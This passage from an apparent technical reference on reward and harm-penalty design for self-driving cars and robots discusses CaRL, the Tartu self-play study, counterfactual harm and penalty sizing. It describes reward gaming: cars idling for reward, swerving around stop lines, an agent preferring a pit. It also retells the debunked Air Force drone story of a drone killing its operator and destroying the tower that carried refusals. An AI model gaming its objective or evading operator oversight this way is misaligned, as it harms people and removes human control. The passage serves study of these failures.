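The simple reward, however, gives the car much less guidance. Jaeger and colleagues trained cars on each reward with two *mini-batch* sizes (the number of simulated steps used for each adjustment to the network). They measured the driving score, the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

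| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

The hints helped at the smaller mini-batch size. At the larger size, the Roach car got stuck standing still on many routes, because it could earn reward for position and heading without moving. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth learning and make it easier to get trapped this way. The result matters because large mini-batches let many computers collect experience in parallel. With 300 million steps of experience and a mini-batch of 16,384, CaRL scored 64. A hand-written planner scored 73, although it receives advance information about which hazard is coming.

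CaRL is also less simple than its slogan of rewarding only route completion, because it has five kinds of soft penalty and six ways to end a run. One soft penalty grows as the car drifts from the lane centre, which is the sort of instruction that Knox and colleagues warn about. The researchers kept it because the car ignored lanes without it.

The single reward also caused a problem after the move to the nuPlan simulator. Every run lasts 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early could no longer gain or lose reward. Training produced aggressive cars that rushed for progress and took less care to avoid collisions. The fix was to add a survival bonus of 0.4 points per step and scale down the reward for progress to make room for it.

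One of CaRL's design principles is that the best policy for the reward should also be the best policy for the benchmark. This works only if the benchmark measures the right things. For nuPlan, the researchers dropped the red-light penalty, partly because the benchmark doesn't count red lights. The resulting objective suits nuPlan's scoring but would be unsuitable for a real junction.

### Red lights, stop signs and crossings in Tartu

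The self-play project in Tartu shows the effects of particular omissions from an objective. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations from their tests in CARLA. About 84% occurred because CARLA defines a violation more broadly than their own simulator did. Their simulator penalised a car only for touching the stop line while the light was red, whereas CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes. The other 16%, or about 18 cases, were the swerves around the stop line.

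Sisask and colleagues propose closing that loophole with an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red, whichever lane the car uses. They add that Gigaflow's cars rarely ran red lights, even though, as far as they know, it modelled the lights in nearly the same way. Training therefore doesn't always produce the bad behaviour that a loophole in the formula allows.

Stop signs had no reward term at all. The city map stores stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line, and because give-way signs are much more common in Tartu, the researchers treated every line as one. They then reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

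- In 62%, there was no other vehicle that the car needed to deal with.
- In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The cars lost points for collisions, so they learned to avoid them, and they mostly stopped when that helped. The stop lines themselves seem to have had almost no influence. In 63 constructed scenes, a car on a main road met a car on a side road with a stop line. The two never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene.

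The objective had no specific term for pedestrian crossings either. When someone was waiting to cross, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14%, passed behind the person in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%.

The same study has evidence on what happens when a score includes an outcome but gives it too little weight. Each simulated car had its own weight for the collision penalty, drawn at random between 0 and 1. If collisions were unrelated to these weights, about 19% would involve at least one car with a weight below 0.1, but 49% did. The penalty clearly affected behaviour, although a car with a high weight could still be hit by one with a low weight.

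These results support a narrower form of premise 2. An outcome that the score leaves out is at risk whenever it conflicts with something the score rewards. The system may still produce it when it coincides with a rewarded outcome, as stopping often did when another car was coming. Designers can't rely on this, because the two may not coincide at the next junction.

No change to the list of outcomes would have properly fixed the impossible cornering in the project's early runs. A car following a bend with a 10-metre radius at 15 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of 22.5 m/s², more than twice the acceleration due to gravity. The simulated tyres supplied this, which ordinary tyres can't do. The researchers then gave each car a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3, which caps its acceleration at that multiple of gravity. A car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide. Penalising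 fast cornering might have hidden the problem, but the simulator would still have allowed cars to corner in ways that real cars can't.

### Simple and detailed rewards

A detailed reward can cover more outcomes and gives a learner feedback at almost every step. But each term can conflict with the others, and each can also reward the wrong behavior. For example, Roach's speed term rewarded waiting at a green light. A simple reward has fewer terms that can go wrong, but the learner may need far more experience, and the reward can easily omit something important.

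The evidence favours keeping hints out of the objective and including as many real outcomes as the designers can measure. Counting the terms in an objective doesn't distinguish hints from outcomes. A penalty for hitting a pedestrian and a bonus for staying in lane each add one term, but the bonus is a hint, while people care about avoiding the collision for its own sake. If the machine can't learn from the outcomes alone, designers can add hints in the potential-based form or phase them out before training ends, and report the true return separately.

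Some outcomes are hard to handle this way. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car gave way properly at a stop line, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human drivers instead. Even an outcome that is easy to detect may need finer distinctions than the formula makes. CaRL, for example, deducts 1 point and ends the run whether the car has hit a lamp post or a child.

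## What counts as harming a person

A *harm penalty* is a negative reward for hurting or endangering a person. It applies only to events the simulator's code can detect. CaRL uses a single deduction for any collision. Designers who want a finer distinction have to choose a measure of harm, and that choice can change which manoeuvre a policy learns.

### Collisions, contact limits, injuries and near misses

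The easiest measure of harm is any collision, since a simulator only has to detect that two shapes overlap. This treats a nudge at walking pace like a fatal impact and ignores who caused the collision. One policy that Sisask and colleagues tested in CARLA had 15 collisions with other vehicles, but five of them are weak evidence about how the policy drives. In three, another vehicle ran into the back of the car. In one, an oncoming driver was in the wrong lane, and in another the car was already in a collision when the route began.

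People who work beside industrial robots sometimes touch them, so engineers limit how hard the contact can be. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) moved most of the requirements from its 2016 specification on such work, ISO/TS 15066, into the current edition of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2. The 2016 limits aimed to keep contact below the onset of pain, with separate values for different parts of the body. They covered pressure as well as force, because the same push hurts more through a narrow edge. The current edition gives limits for *quasi-static* contact, where the robot traps part of the body, and *transient* contact, which is a brief blow. These limits are in an "informative" annex, so they are guidance, not requirements.

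The standard covers workplaces that admit only working adults, and ISO explicitly excludes places open to the public. It therefore doesn't apply to the delivery robot's courtyard full of small children. A pain limit is also of little use for cars, because almost any impact at road speed would exceed it.

A third measure is the probability of serious injury, given the speed of the impact. This is closer to what people care about, but it requires injury data, and the probability depends on the person's age and on which part of the vehicle hits them.

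Designers can also penalise near misses, as CaRL does with its forecast collisions. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so they give a policy more to learn from. But this can also penalise a car for a near miss when it skilfully avoids a child who runs into the road.

### One pedestrian, two manoeuvres

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car. The car can swerve, with a 10% chance of hitting her at 12 metres per second, or brake in its lane, with a 40% chance of hitting her at 3 metres per second. Suppose 40% of impacts at the higher speed cause serious injury, compared with 3% at the lower speed. The numbers are invented, but it is realistic that a collision would be more likely and much milder if the car brakes than if it swerves.

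We can score the two manoeuvres with a flat penalty, with the probability of serious injury, and with two formulas from published simulators. The Tartu project multiplies its collision penalty by 1 + 0.1*v*, where *v* is the speed in metres per second. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) trained a simulated lorry to park a trailer. They multiplied the depth of any overlap with an obstacle by 1 + *v*²/2 to reflect the energy of the impact. The table applies only the speed factor from their formula.

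| Penalty for a collision | Average for swerving | Average for braking | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 1 point | 0.10 | 0.40 | Swerve |
| 1 + 0.1*v* | 0.22 | 0.52 | Swerve |
| 1 + *v*²/2 | 7.3 | 2.2 | Brake |
| Probability of serious injury | 0.040 | 0.012 | Brake |

The flat penalty favours the manoeuvre that causes more than three times as many serious injuries. The Tartu formula does too, because its penalty rises too slowly with speed. The penalty at 12 metres per second is only 1.7 times the penalty at 3, while the chance of serious injury is 13 times as high.

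Impact energy is also an imperfect substitute for injury. An 8% chance of hitting a pedestrian at 30 metres per second is worse than a 5% chance at 40, because either impact would almost certainly cause serious injury. Yet the energy formula gives the 8% chance a lower average penalty, 36 against 40, because energy keeps rising with speed after the injury can hardly get worse.

### Counterfactual harm

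All these measures are based only on what happened or nearly happened. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

One example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a reward for survival would score them equally. But treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have lived without it.

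The definition needs a *default action*, which here is no treatment. If *y* is the actual outcome, *y\** is an outcome that the default action might have produced and *U* is how good an outcome is for the person, then

harm = Σ P(*y\** | what happened) × max(0, *U*(*y\**) − *U*(*y*))

The sum covers everything that might have happened under the default action, and the maximum keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit, and the average benefit minus the average harm equals the total improvement over the default. This is 30% for both treatments (30% − 0% for treatment 1 and 40% − 10% for treatment 2), so an objective that only counts survivors scores them equally. To break the tie, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the ordinary score, where a larger λ means a stronger aversion to causing harm.

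They applied this to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a dose of zero as the default. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% but the benefit to symptoms by only 2%.

They also prove a general weakness in ordinary objectives, which depend only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that a policy can maximise the objective while causing needless harm, even if it is retrained. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a machine is to meet such a change.

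In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so estimating counterfactual harm requires strong assumptions. A simulator makes this much easier, because it can replay a scene with the same random events and a different action.

### Unavoidable collisions, omissions and other people

Vaskov and colleagues used this kind of replay for collisions that the machine can't avoid. Their default was to brake as hard as possible, and they penalised the policy only for violations that it caused or made worse compared with that default. They tested this on the lorry and on a small rover driving around a U-shaped track with unpredictable grip. The default would fail from half of the rover's starting positions and 22% of the lorry's.

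The best counterfactual version caused harm in 2% of runs in the rover task, compared with 4% to 10% for six methods that made no counterfactual comparison at each step. In the lorry task, the best version caused harm in 11% of runs, compared with 16% to 23% for the six methods. However, a different version was best in each task, and the one that was best for the rover caused harm in 17% of the lorry's runs, so the advantage depends on the version and the task. The replays lengthened training by 5% for the rover and 25% for the lorry.

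The comparison has to start early enough. If a car speeds into a blind bend and there is a child in the road, full braking may no longer help, so a comparison starting at that point would show no harm. Vaskov and colleagues make the comparison at every step and follow the consequences forward, which counts the harm against the approach to the bend. The default action also has to be good. Their trained policies sometimes avoided collisions that braking alone could not, so with braking as the default, a policy that failed to avoid them would not have been penalized.

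*Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* (2020) replays a scene with the other drivers behaving differently, to see whether they could have prevented a collision by slowing down or speeding up. This helps explain a crash, but it doesn't clear the automated car of blame, because that car might also have been able to prevent it.

Whether an omission is harmful depends on what the machine was supposed to do. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she owes him nothing, the default is to give him nothing, so she hasn't harmed him. But if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so she has harmed him. A car's default must likewise include its duties. If the default were only to carry on at the same speed, failing to brake for a pedestrian could never count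 as harm.

Harm can also come through other people's reactions. If a car pulls out and a cyclist swerves into the path of a bus, a collision penalty deducts nothing because the car hasn't touched anyone. A counterfactual comparison can detect this harm, but only if the simulated cyclist reacts to the car. The pedestrians in the Tartu simulator walk fixed paths, so they would not react.

Other people's behaviour can also hide a harm. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so. Bob would have lost his property either way, so the plain comparison shows no harm. They therefore hold Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did, which was nothing, and measure only Alice's direct effect. But suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. Alice's reason for shooting is to prevent the torture,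 so leaving out her effect on what Eve does seems wrong. A robbery that prevents a bigger robbery has the same causal structure as this shooting, so the causal model alone isn't enough to decide which comparison to use.

The formula covers one person's welfare, so a designer must decide how to apply it when a car could hit one person to spare others. One way is to add up the harm to each person. Suppose that braking would hit *k* pedestrians and swerving would hit one cyclist, with equally bad injuries. If braking is the default, it scores −*k*. Swerving scores −1 for the injury and a further −λ for causing it. With λ = 0, the car swerves to spare two or more people, but with λ = 1, it swerves only to spare three or more. A designer who raises λ to make the car more careful therefore also decides when it may hit a bystander to spare others.

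### A harm rate in the objective

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a similar comparison into the reward for each step:

reward = outcome − β × harm rate

The *harm rate* is the probability that a person in this situation does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action, and β sets how much the harm rate matters. In a small example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Operating only the first time reduces the total to 29 and the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

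The method was then tested on records of HIV treatment. Ordinary training produced an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. Training with the harm term produced outcomes of 4.90 to 5.70 and harm rates of 0.065 to 0.130, depending on the settings. The treatment choices in the records did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.383.

The evidence for this apparently good tradeoff is thin. The dataset's 8,916 patients are synthetic, although Li and colleagues call it real-world. The data include only each patient's outcome under the treatment they received, so the harm rate depends on an assumed correlation between that outcome and the one they would have had under the reference treatment. No amount of this data can confirm the assumption. Li and colleagues varied the correlation as a check, but the harm rate they report for ordinary training is exactly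 0.268 every time. Their formula depends on the correlation, so the rate should have changed. The evaluation seems to have held the correlation fixed, which makes the check less informative.

A harm rate would also cause two problems in driving. It counts a bruise and a death equally, the same flaw as in the flat collision penalty, though Li and colleagues offer a variant that weighs the size of the loss. Both versions also compare outcomes at the same step as the action, but a car that approaches a crossing too fast may not hit anyone until several seconds later.

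The main objection to every counterfactual measure is that someone has to choose the baseline. Suppose a child runs into the road near a school, and an automated car brakes but still hits her at 5 metres per second. The car did her no harm compared with a typical driver who would have hit her at 8, but it did harm her compared with a careful driver who would have slowed down near the school and stopped in time. A manufacturer could lower its measured harm rate by choosing a worse driver as the baseline.

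Richens and colleagues accept that whoever uses the measure must choose the baseline. They argue that people always have some baseline in mind when they call a treatment harmful, so it is better to state it. This is a good defence of the definition, but users could still choose a baseline that favours them. Designers should fix the baseline before training, explain it, and report the actual injuries alongside the harm rate.

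### The Air Force drone

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone trained in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. In his account, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission. The drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. When the trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment, which the Air Force had never run as a simulation.

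None of this happened, even in a simulator. Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator…* (2023). He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) concluded that there was no evidence for the original account.

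The story is therefore not evidence of what trained drones do, but we can still use it to check whether a list of forbidden acts would work. Suppose ten sites are worth 10 points each and the operator would approve six. The table shows the drone's score under each of four rules if it obeys, attacks the operator, or attacks the tower. Both attacks happen before it receives any orders.

| Scoring rule | Obey | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower |
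|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Same, minus 50 for any loss of contact | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 points per approved site only | 60 | 0 | 0 |

If the designers forbid one act, the drone can get the best score through another. They could add attacking the tower to the list of forbidden acts, but the drone could then jam the radio or fly out of range. The list fails because ignoring the operator still earns 40 points, and the designers would have to anticipate every way the drone could earn them.

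One fix is to penalise the wider outcome, in this case any loss of contact, which covers the operator, the tower and the radio without naming them. But this also penalises the drone when a storm cuts the link, unless the designers compare the result with what would have happened anyway. And it doesn't penalise a drone that receives the refusal and still attacks the site.

The other fix is to give points only for approved sites. A dead operator can't approve anything, so the drone would gain no points by killing the operator. This fix is better for the problem in the story because it doesn't require anyone to predict the method of attack. But the drone could still gain points by obtaining approvals it should not get, for example by presenting a farm building as a missile site. The fix also doesn't protect bystanders near an approved target, so the objective still needs a term for harm to them.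 The War Zone asked why the drone merely lost points for attacking its own side when its designers could have blocked the attack entirely.

### Knowing who is a person

In a simulator, programmers label which objects are people. A deployed machine has to identify people from sensor data, and some systems aren't designed to do this. The perception system planned for the real car in Tartu, for example, does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. A harm penalty can therefore depend on information that the machine won't have in real use.

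Suppose the penalty is 1 point for slowing down for an object, 1,000 for hitting a person and zero for hitting an empty cardboard box. If the simulator gives the policy the true labels, the best policy slows down for people and drives over boxes. Now put that policy in a car where 2% of the objects the classifier labels as boxes are people. Driving on incurs an average penalty of 20 points per object labeled as a box, so the car should slow down for all of them. Instead it will drive over them, because every object labeled as a box in training was a box.

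The penalty was correct, and making it larger would not have helped, because the policy was never penalized for hitting a box. The solution is to train the policy on the labels the real sensors would produce, including their mistakes, while still using the true labels to calculate the score. With the same formula, the car then learns to slow down whenever the object might be a person.

Vaskov and colleagues added noise to the positions and distances that their simulated vehicles observed. Classification errors are harder to simulate, because they are unlikely to be random. A classifier may do well on people walking upright and badly on someone lying in the road or pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags. If the simulator applies the same 2% error rate to all pedestrians, the policy will not learn to be especially careful around the people the real car is most likely to miss.

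## How large a penalty for harm must be

A policy that recognises people perfectly will still endanger them if the penalty for hurting someone is small compared with the reward for completing the task. Most of the designers whom Knox and colleagues surveyed adjusted these values until the driving looked right. A designer can also calculate the penalty, either from the accident risk that people are willing to accept or from the most that a policy could gain by causing harm. These two methods can give very different answers.

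### Parked, crashed or arrived

Knox and colleagues propose a test that needs only arithmetic. It compares three drives: in the first, the car stays parked; in the second, it drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination; in the third, it arrives. Almost everyone would rank arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above a drive that is certain to crash. The designer calculates the return of each drive and checks that the formula ranks them in the same order.

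Nine of the ten reward functions that they studied closely allowed this calculation. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, to which real-world standards don't apply.)

Getting the order right is only the first step, because the gaps between the returns matter too. Suppose the car arrives with probability *p* and otherwise crashes halfway. The formula rates driving and staying parked as equally good when

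G(parked) = *p* × G(arrive) + (1 − *p*) × G(crash)

where G is the return. The crash risk that solves this equation, 1 − *p*, is the formula's *indifference point*. If parking scores 0, arriving 10 and crashing −90, then *p* is 0.9, and driving has the higher average as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten.

A distance is easier to compare with human driving. At the indifference point there are *p*/(1 − *p*) completed trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ended in the crash, so

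kilometres per crash = (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) × trip length

With 10-kilometre trips, the formula in the example breaks even at one crash every 95 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine formulas with US drivers' rates of police-recorded crashes. They took the highest rate, that of drivers aged 16 and 17, and multiplied it by 37, a published estimate of the effect of alcohol, to get a rough figure for drunk teenagers. Even the strictest formula rated driving above parking for a car that crashed up to 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

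The comparison with teenagers has a basis in US law, which lets sober 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk ones. The crash rate above which society would rather a person didn't drive therefore presumably lies between the rates for those two groups. All nine formulas fell far outside that range, even though its upper end is 37 times its lower end.

### Two rewards from 2025

That survey is several years old, so the test is worth running on newer formulas. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars on nine-second traffic scenes recorded from real roads. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for each collision and each time it left the road.

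If a collision ended the trip, the equation would be 0 = *p* − 0.75(1 − *p*), so *p* would be 0.43. Driving would score higher on average than parking at any crash risk below 57%. The published version is more lenient because the car can continue after a collision. A car that crashes once and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, so driving to the goal scores higher than staying parked even if one crash is certain.

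These sums ignore discounting, as Knox and colleagues' sums did. Cornelisse and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second. With that discounting, a car that crashed halfway through a full nine-second trip and then arrived would score about −0.07, slightly worse than parking. So the discount factor alone can change the result of the test.

These cars are meant as stand-in traffic for testing other vehicles, not for use on the road. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that the cars' crash rate, about one every 30 minutes, is much worse than a human driver's. For comparison, they cite a US average of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres.

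CaRL is even more lenient. A route is worth 100 points, so a car that crashes halfway earns 50 and loses 1 for the collision, which leaves 49, while a parked car scores 0. On a 1.5-kilometre route, typical of the test routes that Jaeger and colleagues used, a car earns 1 point every 15 metres. A car that crashed on every trip would therefore outscore a parked one if it drove more than 15 metres before each crash.

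Suppose the designers wanted driving to break even at the US average of one crash per 800,000 kilometres. That is about 533,000 trips of 1.5 kilometres, each worth 100 points, and the penalty would have to cancel all of those points. It comes to about 53 million. For any formula that pays steadily for progress, the rule is

penalty = reward per kilometre × kilometres per crash at the break-even point

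Cornelisse and colleagues also quote a rate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres for harder conditions such as San Francisco's. At that rate, the penalty would be about 1.7 million.

The figure of 53 million is better understood as an upper limit on the penalty than as the correct value. People allow driving at the average human crash rate because they think it is clearly worthwhile, and a penalty of 53 million would make it only just worthwhile. The crash rate of drivers whom society keeps off the road would give a lower limit, which would be smaller but still enormous compared with 1.

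### Why a lenient formula can still produce careful driving

An obvious objection is that a policy that maximises CaRL's reward gains nothing by crashing, because it loses a point and the rest of the route. Other things being equal, fewer crashes mean a higher score.

The results support the objection. CaRL's formula fails the parked-car test badly, but it produced the more careful driver. In Jaeger and colleagues' comparison, cars trained with Roach hit pedestrians about 45 times as often as CaRL's cars did, and hit vehicles about seven times as often. The reward was not the only difference, since CaRL also trained on 30 times as much experience.

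Jaeger and colleagues kept the deduction small because a car crashes on nearly every trip early in training, and a large deduction would penalise it for setting off at all.

The test shows which choice the formula rewards when some risk is unavoidable, not how often a trained car will crash. Suppose thick fog leaves even the best possible policy with a one-in-ten chance of crashing halfway. Under CaRL's formula, setting off averages 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 49 = 94.9 points and waiting until the fog lifts scores 0, so the formula favors setting off.

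Smaller choices involve the same trade-off. The delivery robot from the start of this reference scores 6 for the route across the courtyard and 4 for the street. If the courtyard adds a small risk of injuring a child, the robot will take the street only when that risk multiplied by the penalty exceeds 2. With a penalty of 1,000, it would accept an extra risk of injuring a child of up to one in 500 to save 20 seconds. That robot could still pass the parked-car test easily, because an action certain to injure someone would score far below staying at the depot.

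CaRL's formula also penalizes crashes less near the end of a route, because most of the points lost in a crash are those the car could have earned by completing the route. Before discounting, a crash at the start loses the car 101 points, but a crash with 5% of the route left loses it only 6. The formula therefore protects a pedestrian near the destination much less than one near the start, which no designer would have chosen on purpose.

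The test also shows that a good average score can't justify releasing a car. If a formula gives 49 points to a drive that ends in a crash, a fleet could have an excellent average score despite a very poor safety record.

### A penalty for harm that the policy can always avoid

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) examines how large the penalty must be for the best policy never to cause harm it could avoid.

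Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. Touching her is a violation. A situation is *irrecoverable* if the car hasn't touched her yet but is too close and too fast to stop in time, even with full braking. The engineer has to list only the violations. Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation follows within a fixed number of steps, H, after the car enters an irrecoverable situation. For a car, H is roughly the number of steps it needs to stop.

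They also assume that the world is deterministic, so each action has one definite result. After a violation, the formula deducts C at every step from then on, forever. The bound on C takes three steps:

1. Work out the best that an unsafe action could achieve. The policy might collect the highest possible reward, r_max, for H steps, and then lose C per step. With discounting, that adds up to [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).
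2. Work out the worst that a safe action could lead to. The policy might collect the lowest ordinary reward, r_min, at every step, for a total of r_min / (1 − γ).
3. Choose C so that the first total is smaller than the second. Rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

If this holds, even the least rewarding safe action scores higher than the most rewarding unsafe one. The table gives the minimum for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. Because the deduction repeats forever, C per step has the same effect as a single deduction of 100 × C at the moment of harm. The last column shows this single deduction.

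| Harm follows within | C must exceed | Equivalent single deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 11 |
| 50 steps | 0.65 | 65 |
| 500 steps | 151 | 15,120 |

The penalty needed grows steeply with the delay because of discounting. A deduction 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its face value when the policy chooses an action. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 would reduce the single deduction needed for a 500-step delay to about 650. Discounting less can therefore be as effective against slow-developing harm as penalising more.

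All of these numbers are far smaller than 53 million because they come from deterministic worlds, where the unsafe action always leads to harm and the penalty only has to exceed what the policy could gain. On a real road, a risky action usually ends well, so the penalty must exceed roughly the gain divided by the added risk. If pulling out early gains the car 1 point and adds a one-in-500,000 chance of a crash, the penalty must be more than 500,000 points to make waiting the better choice.

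In practice, the unsafe actions aren't known in advance. The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues built learns a model of how the robot moves, uses it to predict runs of 10 steps, and penalises predicted violations as well as actual ones. It recalculates the penalty C during training from the lowest and highest rewards so far. They tested it on simulated walking and running robots, where a violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. It performed about as well as several other safety methods, with far fewer violations during training.

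The guarantee does not quite cover that algorithm. The proof assumes a model whose range of predictions always includes the true outcome, and a policy that plans for the worst prediction in that range. Thomas and colleagues found that averaging the predictions worked better, probably because planning for the worst made the robots too cautious to explore.

### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) brings chance into the calculation. It starts with a small example equivalent to this one. An agent stands one move from a pit and two moves from a goal in the opposite direction. It loses 1 point per move, and the run ends at the pit or the goal. The agent loses 2 points by reaching the goal but only 1 by falling into the pit, so the best policy is to step into the pit. To change that, the designers must raise the total loss for falling in above 2 points.

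Any formula that subtracts points for time carries this danger. If a delivery robot loses 0.1 points a second and can end its run by toppling into a canal, it may score higher by doing so when the remaining trip is long enough.

Now add chance. With probability *p*, the agent's first move takes it the wrong way, and with the same probability its last move towards the goal fails and leaves it where it was. The penalty for the pit now has to outweigh the time the agent might waste, even though the agent controls only part of what happens. Two quantities capture this:

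- The *diameter*, D, is the longest time, on average, that the agent could take to finish from any position, under any policy that does eventually finish.
- The *controllability*, K, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. For each pair of policies, find the position where their chances differ most. K is the smallest of those differences. It is 1 if the agent's choices settle everything and close to 0 if luck does.

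The *Minmax penalty* is then

(r_max − r_min) × D / K

or the largest ordinary deduction, if that is bigger. In the example without chance, D is 2 and K is 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 2, which is exactly right. If *p* is 0.4, K falls to 0.2 and the penalty rises to 10.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that with any penalty above the Minmax value, the best policy has the lowest possible chance of ending in the pit, whatever the task rewards, and that with any smaller penalty it does not. The second result is too strong, as their own example shows. With *p* at 0.4 and a penalty of 5, which is below the Minmax value, heading for the goal averages −3.6 and heading for the pit averages about −4.1, so the agent already heads for the goal. Their plots also show safe behaviour at penalties below the Minmax value when *p* is close to 0.5. The formula therefore gives a penalty that is large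 enough, but not necessarily the smallest one that works.

Calculating D and K means examining every possible policy, which is infeasible for a realistic task. In practice, the agent tracks the highest and lowest of the state values it already estimates during training and uses the difference between them as the penalty. This rule works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. The latest version of the work, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), is built around it.

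In the 2023 version, the estimates start at zero, so the penalty starts small and grows as the agent learns what it can gain and lose. Each accident pushes the lowest estimate down further, which raises the penalty. In a highly random environment, where accidents keep happening, these increases take the place of dividing by K.

The first experiment used a grid with a goal and a patch of lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own. Larger fixed penalties for the lava made learning slower. The next experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a small robot steers towards a goal among hazards. The researchers made the task harder by ending the run at any collision. They compared the learned penalty with ordinary training, which used a 1-point penalty for each collision, and with two methods designed to keep accidents within a stated limit, here zero. Robots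 trained with the other methods often hit the hazards, while the robot with the learned penalty reached its goals and mostly avoided them. A 2024 poster on ROSARL adds runs in which the robot chose a short or a long safe route depending on the amount of noise.

These results are encouraging, but the method addresses a narrower question than the parked-car test. "Safe" here means having the lowest achievable chance of harm, no matter how much worse the task is done. The theory also rules out standing still forever by assuming that a policy that never finishes has an unlimited loss. A real car can stay in the garage, and if that counts as finishing, it is the policy with the lowest chance of harm. The Minmax penalty can be used to put safety ahead of the delivery, but not to decide how much risk the delivery is worth.

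### Larger penalties in theory and in training

Some theory supports simply choosing a very large penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in a deterministic world, some finite penalty always produces a best policy that avoids failure whenever failure is avoidable, and that performs the task at least as well as any other policy that does so. Larger penalties preserve both properties.

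A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect its score. A harsh penalty therefore need not make a machine too cautious if it can avoid failure entirely. But if every trip carries some risk, even the best possible driving incurs some penalty on average. Each increase in the penalty then lowers the average score for driving, until the best policy is to stay parked.

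Massiani and colleagues warn that even where the theory holds, a very large penalty can discourage exploration during training and make the calculation numerically unstable. They advise using the smallest sufficient penalty, although designers often can't calculate it.

The penalty of 53 million illustrates how severe this instability can be. Suppose a car crashes once in 533,000 trips. Its true average score is close to zero, because the rare penalty cancels the points from all the other trips. But nearly every sample of a thousand trips contains no crash and averages 100, while a sample with one crash averages about −53,000. The designers would need about 53 million trips to estimate the true average to within about 10 points, and they would need that many again each time the policy changed. A network trained on such scores will usually get no signal from the penalty, but will occasionally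 receive a huge correction that can wreck what it has learned about everything else.

The most common failure is a policy that keeps the car still. Cornelisse and colleagues explain why. An untrained car steers at random, so it is much more likely to hit the edge of the road than to reach its goal. It receives almost nothing but penalties, and its estimates of what will happen next become too pessimistic. Training then makes the actions that led to the penalties less likely, mainly accelerating. The car learns to stay on the road by not moving, so it never reaches the goal and never learns that driving can earn a reward.

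The car drives so badly at that stage that parking scores higher than setting off, but parking also prevents it from learning to drive better. If it crashes on 99 trips out of 100, with a reward of 1 for a completed trip and a penalty of 0.75 for a crash, setting off averages about −0.73 and parking scores 0.

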